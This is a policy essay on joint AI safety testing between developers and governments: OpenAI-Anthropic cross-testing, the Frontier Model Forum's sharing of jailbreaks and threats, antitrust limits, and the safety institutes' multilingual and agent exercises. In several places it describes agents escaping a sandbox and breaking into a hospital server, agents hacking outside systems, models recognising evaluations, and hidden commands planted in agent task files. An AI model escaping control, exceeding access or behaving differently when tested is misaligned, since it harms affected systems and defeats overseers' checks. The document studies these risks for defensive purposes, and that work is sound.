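Safety testing is hard to distinguish from product development. An engineer who sends Claude 500 programming problems might be checking whether it writes insecure code, comparing it with an unreleased OpenAI model, or collecting answers to train that model. The requests would look the same to Anthropic. If testers use ordinary customer accounts, the model's owner decides what the requests were for and can close the accounts. A separate testing contract could name the protected accounts, list the permitted uses and require notice before either side ends access.

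OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2026, this time as the supplier. In August it announced plans to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor, which the rival developer SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of use. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that by December the two had agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. This was a commercial supply deal, but it suggests that more specific terms can sometimes keep access open between rivals.

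### The agreement drafted in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding testing agreement. *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives a fuller account of the terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise to keep none of the other's data.

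| Question | The 2025 exercise | The 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Released models, tested for harmful conduct and reliability | Commercial models, tested for flaws and hidden dangers |
| Who takes part? | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two companies |
| What access do they get? | API access, with some filters relaxed | API access, with nothing reported about filters |
| Who keeps the data? | No published rule, though both companies quoted transcripts | Neither side keeps the other's data |
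| Who sees the results? | The public, in two reports | Not reported |
| How can a member leave? | No published rule | Not reported |

The draft would have made the arrangement legally binding but not given access to any new class of model. It isn't known which company insisted on excluding unreleased models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give independent evaluators access to some unreleased models, so it seems less worried about outsiders in general than about competitors.

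*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests why a developer might be cautious about letting a rival test its model. The rival learns where the model fails and collects replies that it could use for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. A warning from the rival also creates legal risk, because it would prove that the developer knew of a danger. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar tests between companies, said that if a developer released a model after such a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

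Ehsan concludes that tests between rivals almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because companies that refuse them avoid this risk. The 2025 exercise is evidence against that conclusion, since both companies took part voluntarily and published unflattering results. But it covered only models already on sale. If a rival warned about an unreleased model, the developer would have to either delay the launch or go ahead with the warning on record. The legal argument therefore better explains why unreleased models were excluded than why companies would refuse to test each other at all.

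Competition law was probably not the main obstacle, at least for OpenAI. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for an exemption from competition law (Digi.no, *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*).

### Whether the talks continued

News reports differ on what happened to the draft. Mint reported that the companies were still negotiating, and Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that details might change as negotiations continued. But Ehsan repeats a claim from the podcast The AI Daily Brief that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

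These accounts appear to originate with The Information, which relied on one anonymous source. 聯合新聞網 dates the discussions to earlier in 2026 and says it was unclear whether the companies had finalised an agreement. Neither company commented. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 describes the talks as ongoing in its headline, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, but places them earlier in the year in its text. Other outlets probably also presented past talks as current ones.

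It is fairly clear that lawyers for both companies discussed the terms in the table and that no signing had become public by December 2026. The companies may well have abandoned the deal, but the evidence for that is a second-hand claim with no named source and no date.

### Checking a promise to keep no data

If OpenAI tests Claude through an API, Anthropic receives OpenAI's questions and OpenAI receives Claude's replies. Anthropic could train Claude on the questions, which would spoil the test, and OpenAI could use the replies for distillation. News reports of the draft do not define "data", so the promise might have covered the questions, the replies or both. They also don't explain how either company would have checked compliance.

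One way to check the promise would start with a written list of everything it covers, such as questions, replies, backup copies and staff notes, with a deletion date for each. The companies would then run all tests through dedicated accounts and a separate group of computers, so that an auditor would have fewer places to search. They would also encrypt the stored material. Destroying the key at the end would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including any forgotten backup.

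An auditor could then compare the two companies' records. Anthropic's main behavioural test in 2025 used roughly 26,000 replies from the tested model, across about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 longer ones with about 40 each. If the developer had recorded sending 26,000 replies and the tester's deletion log covered only 25,400, the auditor would ask about the other 600.

The tester could also include invented facts in its questions, such as details about the life of a chemist who doesn't exist. If the developer's next model could supply those facts, the developer had probably trained it on the test. If the model couldn't, that wouldn't show much about whether it had been trained on the test, because models don't reproduce everything in their training data.

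These checks can't prove that every copy has been deleted. An employee could photograph a screen before the deletion date, and staff will remember what they learned about a rival's weaknesses. But the checks make large-scale copying harder to hide, and a binding contract would let the injured company sue if it found evidence.

Deleting data too early is a problem too, because errors can go unnoticed. OpenAI discovered its grading errors in 2025 by reading Claude's replies. If it had deleted the replies as soon as the grader scored them, it would have published results showing a misleading gap between the two companies' models. It would therefore be sensible to delete the data only after both sides have checked the results.

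### Testing without seeing the model or the questions

A secure enclave could remove much of the need for trust. This is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program inside the enclave. A test would run as follows:

1. Both companies read and approve the testing program, and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
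2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint. Both companies check that it matches.
3. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with its questions. Each releases its decryption key only to the enclave that passed the check.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the replies and releases only what the companies agreed on, such as one score for each subject.
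5. The enclave erases the model, the questions and the keys.

The tester never holds the model or its replies, and the developer never sees the questions, so neither has anything to delete. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a pilot of this approach with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, so it tested the procedure without having to protect a valuable model. A current model is far larger and runs across many chips, all of which the enclave would have to protect.

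Enclaves have other weaknesses. Both companies have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The tester also needs evidence that the developer supplied the same model its customers use. And if the enclave releases only scores, nobody can check the replies for grading errors. The companies could agree to release a random sample of replies, but this would reveal some of the questions and some of the model's behaviour.

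Enclaves are one way to run a double-blind test, in which the tester can't see the model and the developer can't see the questions. A simpler version hides only identities. A neutral host could label the six models from the 2025 exercise A to F and pass requests to them. The host might be the industry standards body that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed. Testers wouldn't know when they were grading their own company's model. Developers wouldn't know which requests came from a rival, though their servers would still receive the questions.

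Anthropic used a limited form of blinding in 2025. Claude graded many of the conversations, and it did not see which model had produced them unless the model identified itself. Hiding a model's identity from human testers would be harder, since someone who works with Claude every day may recognise its style.

The simpler version also conflicts with a term of the 2025 exercise, under which developers relaxed their filters for the testers. Developers can't relax filters for one group of requests without knowing which requests belong to it. They could relax them for everything the host sends, but then they would know that all of those requests were tests. Blinding the developer also wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test. OpenAI found that reasoning models from both companies sometimes concluded without prompting that they were being evaluated, which may have changed how they behaved.

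## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share threats and vulnerabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for a few weeks in 2025, whereas the Frontier Model Forum runs a channel through which its member companies can warn one another about dangers at any time. The March 2025 agreement behind the channel allows members to share information but, as far as the Forum has described it, does not require them to.

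### What members can share and how they can use it

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and data poisoning (planting corrupt material in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the name of a likely attacker or the technical traces of an intrusion. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

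The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents, and all nine must serve safety or security. Suppose Google finds a wording that gets its model to explain how to grow a pathogen, and shares that wording with Meta. Meta can block the wording, train its own model to refuse it and add it to its tests, but can't use it to persuade Google's customers to switch.

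The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the teams who build defences get information they can act on and keep taking part. That is plausible, since vague warnings waste people's time. But the Forum also spent a year settling the scope with its members' experts and lawyers, and Underdal's law predicts a narrow result whenever every party must agree. The public record can't show which explanation matters more.

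| Question | What the Forum has published |
|---|---|
| What is covered? | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Who takes part? | Member companies, with plans to admit other leading developers |
| What access do they get? | Whatever the sender chooses to send, with no stated right to examine its models |
| Who keeps the data? | No published rule on storage or deletion, only the nine permitted uses |
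| Who sees the results? | Members, with occasional summaries for the public |
| How can a member leave? | No published rule |

Less is known about how members pass warnings to each other. Before the agreement, the Forum tried out sharing with work its members were publishing anyway. Anthropic had written up several jailbreaks and OpenAI had reported on people misusing its models, and the Forum helped notify the relevant researchers at other companies. It now describes "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange. It hasn't explained whether warnings pass through its own staff, whether a sender can stay anonymous, or how soon after a discovery a member should send one.

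The agreement is not public. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were available, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called its implementation and use "unclear". The Forum published the list of permitted uses the following year but has said little else about how the channel works.

### What the Forum says members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the agreement's first year had led to concrete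 improvements in members' safety and security.

Outsiders can't check any of this. The Forum doesn't publish how many warnings members have shared, when they shared them, or any example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. A reader can't tell whether all the members contribute or two of them supply nearly all the warnings. Keeping the jailbreaks secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers. But a yearly count of warnings in each category, with the typical delay between discovery and sharing, would show how much members use the channel without revealing any jailbreaks.

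Good compliance would not show that the agreement increases sharing, either. If sharing is voluntary, a member that sends nothing all year hasn't broken the agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned of a similar problem with treaties.

### Who is inside and who is outside

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee on 4 June that all six of the Forum's members were party to the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

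The agreement leaves out Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Canada's Cohere, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Blocking a jailbreak is partly a weakest-link good, because an attacker can still try the same jailbreak on an outsider's model, but sharing makes the six members' own models safer.

The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. Sharing with a company such as Cohere would be easier than sharing with Chinese developers, because some members see the Chinese companies as one of the threats that the Forum should share information about.

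### When a member's own model acts without permission

The categories fit attacks on a model by outsiders better than they fit incidents caused by the model itself. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, inside a sealed computer environment. The agent escapes, breaks into a hospital's server and copies some files, and the developer notices nine days later.

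This hardly counts as a threat under the agreement, which uses the word for attacks on models. The hole in the sealed environment could count as a vulnerability, because it let the model do something its makers didn't intend, but all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve people trying to get round a model's safeguards. The closest match is probably model autonomy, which the agreement lists under capabilities of concern. That category covers what a model can do, so the developer could warn the others that its agents can escape from this sort of environment without mentioning that one had done so, or that nobody noticed for nine days.

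The missing facts might be the most useful ones. Another developer that heard about the nine days could check how quickly its own monitoring would raise an alarm. The published terms don't forbid the sender to include such details, and a willing company could probably report everything under vulnerabilities and capabilities, but a reluctant one could read those terms narrowly and send almost nothing.

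The question became practical in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. The Frontier Model Forum's accounts of what members had shared date from before those breaches became public, and they mention no incident caused by a member's own model. The Forum also says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting, so a company can't meet a legal duty to report by telling the other members.

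### Shared enemies and private failures

Members have been more willing to cooperate against an outside opponent. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation of their models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

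Copying on this scale requires huge numbers of requests, often from many accounts. If OpenAI notices 3,000 new accounts sending similar programming questions and finds that they share payment details, it can describe the pattern to Anthropic and Google, which can then search for the same customers. Each company has a commercial reason to join in, since US officials have estimated, according to an anonymous source, that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

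Copying models also poses a safety risk, according to Meserole, because a copy can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy once its makers release it openly. But companies would want to stop the copying even if it were safe, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share information that hurts them.

A company that reports the escaped agent in the hospital example gets much less in return. The other members learn from its mistake, while the reporting company takes on the same legal and reputational risks that make companies wary of outside testers.

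Voluntary sharing will therefore probably produce plenty of warnings about attackers and too few about the sender's own failures. The items the Forum has named mostly fit this pattern. Jailbreaks are a partial exception because they reveal a weakness in the sender's model, but all developers have that weakness and some publish their jailbreaks anyway. Members may also have shared embarrassing incidents without outsiders knowing.

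### Which exchanges competition law makes risky

The Hindustan Times reported that companies held back even on sharing information about copying because they weren't sure what competition law allowed them to tell each other. In June, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls, and said it would be especially valuable on distillation. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

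Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", so a court first looks for an agreement. Felstead applies this to a scheme that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one of them finds a dangerous ability. The legal risk depends heavily on how the developers arrange the pause.

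| What developers do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One pauses on its own, with no understanding between rivals | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They exchange jailbreaks, safety tests or incident reports | Probably lawful, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| They hire the same auditor, and each promises it to pause if any rival's model fails | Uncertain |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High risk, because it restricts output |
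| They set a minimum price for their safest models | Illegal, even if the money pays for safety research |
| They pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

The shared auditor is the hardest case. Suppose five developers each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. One company's model fails a test of weapons knowledge, the auditor tells the other four, and their contracts require them to stop developing similar models. The developers have no contracts with each other, but one failed test has reduced the output of four of them. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for antitrust law's more lenient "rule of reason", though not a certain defence.

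Warnings about copying fall between safety work and commerce. If OpenAI describes some suspicious accounts and Anthropic decides for itself whether to block them, the two have shared facts about misuse. But if they agree to refuse service to a cheaper Chinese competitor, they may have organised a boycott, which is harder to defend. The information could be identical in both cases, so it makes sense for members to let each recipient decide how to respond.

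A sympathetic regulator can't remove the whole risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal competition law, but states and private companies can also sue, and a private plaintiff may win three times its losses. In December 2024, the two federal agencies also withdrew their guidelines on which kinds of cooperation between competitors were usually safe.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests several remedies. The agencies could restore the guidelines and add AI safety research to them. Congress could copy the protection companies already have for sharing information about cyber threats. It could also extend a law that treats joint research leniently but currently excludes agreements to limit output. In the meantime, developers can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before carrying it out.

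### The exemption that developers asked for

Two US senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), it would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, Chinese attempts to extract data, and loss of control over AI systems. The Forum's own categories handle loss of control least clearly. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill. By mid-September, however, Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal that year.

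That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the more ambitious request that developers slow down together, and said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, Chris Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver, and compared safety work between AI rivals to cooperation between airlines.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was defending safety work that the companies had already begun, whereas Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development, which is much closer to an agreement to restrict output. In June, Felstead had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that competition law might prevent a pause of the kind Anthropic had raised.

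Amodei's request met opposition. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulation at the same time. He was concerned that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the established ones cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion. He does not oppose all guidance, since in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the guidelines. Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

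Several competition lawyers thought existing law already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, but the developers kept asking for an exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

The critics have a good case against a broad exemption, which could protect an agreement to delay products or keep prices high. Their case against written guidance for exchanges like the Forum's is weaker, because guidance can exclude prices and launch dates while letting cautious lawyers see what they may approve. Competition law also does little to explain why companies stay silent about their own failures, since a report on how an agent escaped from a test need not mention prices, customers or future products.

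### Whether news of a rival's progress speeds up a race

Some exchanges could be lawful and still make AI development more dangerous. If a company learns that a rival's unreleased model can already run a cyberattack without help, it may hurry to catch up and spend less time on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this risk mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

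In the model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

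The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster. The paper finds that more teams and more enmity can each increase the danger. More surprisingly, it also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

Teams may take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and full enmity, meaning each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If both know these capabilities, the weaker team will drop every precaution if that lets it win, because it has nothing to lose. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.3, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. If neither knew who was ahead, each might keep more precautions, because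 cutting them would often not change who won.

The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams under different assumptions. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown. "Half enmity" means that a team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own.

| Range of capability and level of enmity | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
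|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI developers can't choose it, because they test their own models all the time. The useful comparison for them is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival raises the danger in the top row, makes no difference in the middle row and lowers it in the bottom row. At half enmity, a team that discovers it is well ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, and the team behind has less reason to take risks. The case against sharing therefore depends on how hostile the developers are and how widely their abilities differ.

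Researchers have since questioned other parts of the racing argument. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which the time needed to win can vary. When the race can be won quickly, developers that ignore precautions tend to win, and society is worse off. But in the model, a developer's interests conflict with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing.

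Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also leave out the main purpose of the Forum's agreement, because teams in their model can't teach each other how to be safe. If Microsoft sends Amazon a jailbreak and a way to block it, Amazon gets a safer model with less work and learns little about how far ahead Microsoft is. The racing objection therefore applies only weakly to such exchanges.

This objection applies more strongly to sharing capabilities of concern, since a warning about a dangerous ability can also reveal a breakthrough. A sender can reduce the problem by leaving out what recipients don't need. If agents can escape from a common type of test environment, for example, the sender can describe the flaw and how to fix it without saying which model escaped, how well that model performs or when it will go on sale.

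## Governments test AI models together and with developers

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they have fewer commercial secrets to protect from one another than the companies in the Frontier Model Forum. Since late 2024, institutes from several continents have tested models together, mostly ones that anyone can download, to learn how joint tests should work. Individual developers let the US or UK institute test unreleased models under separate agreements.

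### Three institutes get different scores for one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US was the first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

Shortly before the meeting, the US, UK and Singapore institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is an "open-weight" model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and knew that leading models already found at least two of them too easy. That hardly mattered, because the pilot was a trial of the testing process. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

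| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's score was still more than six points below the US score. The teams exchanged code, read the model's replies together and found that the gap arose because their software picked out final answers differently and set different limits on the length of replies. If a model reasons correctly but reaches the length limit before giving its answer, the software marks the question wrong. After Singapore corrected its figure, the largest gap between institutes was 1.6 points.

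The three countries deliberately ran the reading test differently. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, Singapore added four examples, and the US gave detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have passed Llama on the US result and failed it on the other two. All three scores are correct, but the US score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the UK score is closer to what it does for someone who types a plain question.

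The US also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The Network's second exercise, published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger half, in which Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

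The institutes took about 700 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and translated all or some of them into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A third model graded the replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Staff at the institutes then graded the replies in the languages they knew, and their grades replaced the third model's where the two differed.

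Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and none was lower by more than about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaks drew unacceptable replies most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded to them acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

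The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than any gap between English and another language. Relying on the automatic grader alone could therefore have shown a false difference between languages or hidden a real one.

Most disagreements between the automatic and human graders involved replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The automatic grader accepted the reply because it was factual and included a caution, while the human grader rejected it because it helped the user do something intrusive.

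Translation caused other problems. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about wrongdoing no longer described anything wrong. When asked in Telugu about the family of a man in Yokohama, a model gave a rambling reply that switched partway into English and included Reese Witherspoon's birthplace. The institutes added a "not applicable" grade for such replies, which were neither safe nor unsafe.

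Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few graders and that the results come from a single run in each language. The finding about automatic graders is probably more reliable than the ranking of languages, because the graders failed in the same way across several languages and kinds of harm.

### Whether the United States took part

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants in the language half of the exercise, but not the United States. Vij and colleagues list the same nine. However, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary from the time of the Paris summit, credits the US with input and analysis in the hacking half.

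In that half, the UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from France. Members then studied records of the model's actions. The Australian page and the full report describe only the language tests, which is probably why they omit the US. The US took part in the exercise but had a small role, and the full report names no American among those who worked on the language tests.

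In the hacking half, the members also applied a lesson from the pilot by agreeing on prompts in advance and using the same software, Inspect, which UK AISI had written. This meant they did not have to reconcile their results afterwards.

### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants, again without the US. American officials did attend the directors' meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The hacking tests also used the US institute's version of Cybench.

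Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, one built on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport, while others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, a file the agent was told to open might contain a hidden command to send the user's money to a stranger, or one of the tweets it was told to post might include a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they never actually sent any money or data.

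The agent built on the large model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the other agent passed 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. If an agent handled 40 of 100 harmless tasks safely, leaked information in 30 and got stuck in the other 30, its pass rate would be 40%, even though it acted unsafely in only 30 tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend recording safety failures and ability failures separately.

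The agents sometimes noticed that the situation was artificial. One applied for a US social security number under an invented identity, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. It's hard to tell whether such an agent would do the same with a real form.

Automatic grading of agents was less reliable than it had been for written replies. The two grading models disagreed with humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and were usually more lenient. If an agent began a malicious task and paused to ask for details, human graders failed it for starting, but a grading model might pass it because it hadn't finished. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the figures don't show exactly how much harder agents are to grade.

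### What the records of the hacking tests revealed

The UK led the half on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the Office's role. The testers gave two open models the Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from another benchmark, Intercode. They changed one setting at a time: the agents' instructions, their tools, the number of attempts, the amount of text they could produce, or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is.

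Most changes made little difference. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate and barely affected Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account, reverses the two models, but the full report consistently names Model E as the one whose success rate fell.

The number of attempts mattered more. Model F solved each of 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed it on others, so a tester who allowed one attempt per task would have got a different list of solved tasks each time they ran the test. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that institutes can save money by stopping at five.

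A score alone would also have misled testers about why the models failed. Doubling Model E's text allowance produced almost no extra successes, even though the model had used up the whole allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. It spent the extra text on approaches that didn't work. The records also showed faults in the test computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Those faults may have caused some of the failures, in which case the published success rates are too low.

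The testers could find all this because they had complete records of each attempt. An institute that gets only scores from a developer can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken test.

### Terms that let members choose

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits its members to little, and they can skip a joint exercise or withhold a test result without breaching it. Their work on testing "may" include joint exercises and sharing results from domestic tests, and they will act "in line with our mandates". The statement also sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, each qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

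| Question | The Network's joint exercises |
|---|---|
| What is covered? | Methods of testing, tried out on risks such as fraud, privacy and hacking |
| Who takes part? | Whichever of the ten members choose to, with Singapore and the UK among the leaders each time |
| What access do they get? | Mostly open-weight models, which members can run on their own computers |
| Who keeps the data? | The language exercise put its test prompts online for anyone to use |
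| Who sees the results? | The public, though the later reports mostly hide which model got which score |
| How can a member leave? | The mission statement has no exit rule, and a member can simply skip an exercise |

An advantage of these loose terms is that the least willing member limited only its own contribution. Underdal's law applies when an agreement needs everyone's consent, and none of the exercises required it. Three institutes could lead the pilot without waiting for the other seven members, and nine members could test agents without the US.

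Using open-weight models also prevented developers from vetoing the exercises. An institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test one, and can show its transcripts to nine other governments without breaking a confidentiality agreement. But a test can't delay the release of a model that people can already download. Developers also keep many of their most capable models closed, so the institutes mostly developed methods on models that were easier to obtain than the ones that worry governments most.

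The Network also avoided judging products. In its February 2025 summary, it told readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The language report names its two models but calls them A and B when it gives their scores, and the report on agents does not name its models.

This condition protects the developers and does little to hinder better testing, since readers can learn that automatic graders miss half-hearted warnings without knowing which model gave them. But a hospital trying to choose a safe model needs to know which model produced which results. Caution was reasonable after single runs with few graders, because a precise-looking ranking could have misled buyers. In the language exercise, however, the condition offered limited protection, because the prompts are public and anyone can download both models and repeat the test.

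### Who sets the rules of a joint test

A country can take part in a joint test without having a say in how it is run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role in the test of agents as "extractive collaboration". Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the tasks into Kiswahili, graded the results and helped analyse the hacking tests. But Singapore and the UK set the framework and kept responsibility for running the tests. The study found no record that Kenya ran any models itself or could have started another round.

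The study also questions whether the framework suited Kenya. The framework's tasks reflected regional risks, but Singapore's criteria determined the scores, and the automatic graders disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

"Extractive" is a harsh word for an exercise that named Kenya's staff as co-authors and published its findings for everyone. Central control also has a technical justification, because the pilot had shown how quickly scores diverge when each institute uses its own method. But the same institutes don't have to choose the common method every time. Kenya could have led the fraud tests with Singapore's software, and the results would have been just as comparable. The complaint is fairest when applied to what institutes could do afterwards, because one that has only supplied tasks and grades can't repeat the test when a new model reaches its country.

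France and South Korea had somewhat more independence because each also had the means to run its own experiments and pursue its own questions. South Korea varied the temperature for the fraud and leak tasks and found no significant effect on safety, and it found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud. France tried simpler instructions for the automatic grader.

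### A new name and a turn to written guidance

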